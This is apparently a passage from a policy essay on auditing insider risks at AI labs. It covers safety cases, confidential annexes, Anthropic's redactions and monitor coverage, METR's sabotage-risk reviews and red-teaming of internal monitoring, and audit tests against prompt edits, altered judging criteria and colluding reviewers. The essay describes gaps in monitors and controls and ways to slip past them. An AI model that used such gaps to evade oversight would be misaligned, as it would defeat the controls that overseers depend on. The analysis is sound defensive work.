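The laws leave companies much freedom over what they report about internal use. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format that would satisfy all three laws. Each company would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The safety case would address AI models that misbehave separately from people who misuse them. For each, the company would sort its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

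The insider part was designed mainly to address theft, sabotage and misuse of powerful internal models, so the last column of the table adapts it to the three routes.

| Factor | Evidence in the proposal | What a regulator would need for prompts, criteria and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could an insider do the harm? | How much more an internal model helps with weapons than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Which permissions and skills each change requires |
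| Motive: would an insider want to? | Background checks, recorded security violations, number of people flagged | The same, plus conflicts of interest between reviewers and customers |
| Opportunity: could it happen unnoticed? | Number of people at each level of access, logging, multi-person authorisation, break-in tests | Number of people who can change each control alone, and the results of tests on approvals, anchors and reviewers |

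A company can sometimes argue that insiders lack the means to build a weapon because its internal model adds little to what public models offer, but it can't argue that they lack the means to change a prompt, since anyone with permission to edit can delete a line. Evidence about motive is also weak. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, but a company that barely looks for insiders would also report a low number. For the three routes, a safety case therefore has to depend mostly on evidence that insiders lack the opportunity. Delaney and colleagues consider such arguments strongest when a company regularly tests its controls by attacking them.

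The proposal also leaves out much of what an insider could do to a public assistant, because it covers harm by insiders only when it is done through internal models. Updating a system prompt doesn't by itself require a new report, though the company may mention it in the next quarterly one. If a change undermines the safety case, the company has 14 days to submit an updated one.

The exemption for prompts treats an update as minor regardless of its effect, although the *History Anchors* experiments showed that a single added sentence can make unsafe choices far more common. The exemption is understandable, because a regulator who received every edit would soon stop reading them. A better trigger would be a measured effect, such as a large fall in correct refusals on any dangerous topic, whether the cause was a new model, a new cut-off or one deleted line.

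### Who should be allowed to read the details

Under the proposal, regulators would receive the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, separate from the report on AI misbehaviour. The proposal keeps the annex confidential because details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting could guide a malicious insider. It compares the annex to the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), which organisations rarely publish.

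Secrecy is justified for some details. Anchor sets and seeded items work best if nobody knows which cases are tests, and a detector is less useful once everyone knows its exact threshold. But withholding information from the public does little to keep it from insiders. Anthropic removes details of its protections from the public version of its safety roadmap to avoid informing attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees.

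Anthropic has begun to limit internal access as well. Until July 2026, its policy was to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them only a minimally redacted version and guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need tighter limits inside a growing company. Such limits do more to address insider threats than redacting the public version does.

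Redacting the exceptions to a security control also makes it much harder for outsiders to check a claim that the control exists. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Two-party approval for access to the weights is one of the ten, so the public can't tell whether it has exceptions.

The same report shows how public disclosure can help outsiders scrutinize a company. Anthropic published the share of internal AI traffic that its monitors check, which ranges from 100% in one category to 0.02% in another. Those figures allowed the blogger to point out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating had all occurred on traffic monitored at 0.2%. If the figures had been in a confidential annex, only a regulator could have made that connection, and Delaney and colleagues admit that their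 system depends on regulators' capacity to assess what they receive.

A company could publish whether each control needs two people to change it, how many people can approve a change, how many emergency changes it made and how many unapproved changes it found. An insider could learn most of this at work anyway. The company could put the contents of anchor sets, detectors' thresholds and the names of approvers in the annex. The public would then know what the company claims, but somebody with access to the annex would still have to check those claims.

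### What an outside auditor would need to see

Outside audit is one way to do this. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. How useful an audit is against prompt changes, altered judging criteria and colluding reviewers will depend on which records the auditor can get.

In one precedent for showing confidential material to outsiders, Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher, concluding that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published these criticisms even though it had access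 to confidential material.

A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. All this work concerned risks from AI models, but an auditor could test controls on people in the same way.

Full outside reviews are still mostly optional. Anthropic has to commission one only if a model can automate AI research and the public report is significantly redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. GovAI objects that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

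To test the three routes, an auditor would need different material for each.

| Route | Material | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes | Every assembled prompt that was live during the year, the signed approvals, and the history of who could approve | Match each live text to an approval; have staff try to publish a harmless edit with only one approval |
| Judging criteria | All versions of the criteria, stored scores, a sample of unflagged outputs, and every change to the anchor baseline | Send the auditor's own labelled cases through the live filter; rescore old outputs with an archived judge |
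| Review decisions | The full decision and assignment logs, with codes in place of names, and the original items | Reread randomly chosen approvals; compare reviewer–customer pairs |

The auditor has to choose the samples and test cases. If the company knows them in advance, it can prepare for them, even if it means well. The auditor also needs the history of the whole period, because someone can make and reverse an edit like the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt between two visits. Hourly copies of the audit log's latest hash would show whether anyone had rewritten that history.

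A complete log matters as much as an unaltered one. During the eleven-month gap at Anthropic, an auditor who asked for the classifier's flags on contractors' chats would have received an empty file, just as if there had been no violations. Comparing the number of exchanges (133 million) with the number the classifier had scored (zero) would have revealed the problem immediately. Auditors should make this comparison for every product and every group of users, including contractors.

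For review decisions, even a clean sample leaves room for collusion. Suppose an auditor rereads 300 random approvals and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all approvals were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

so the true rate is probably below 1%. But if a corrupt reviewer approved 20 harmful items for an accomplice among 10,000 approvals (invented figures), the rate would be only 0.2%, and the chance of a clean sample would be 55%. The auditor therefore also has to look for reviewers who approve unusually many items for one customer, and reread those.

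The auditor's public report could leave out the test cases and thresholds and still state, for each route, whether one person could have made a harmful change alone at any time during the year. It could also state how many changes lacked a valid approval, whether the company found those changes itself, and how long it took to find them.
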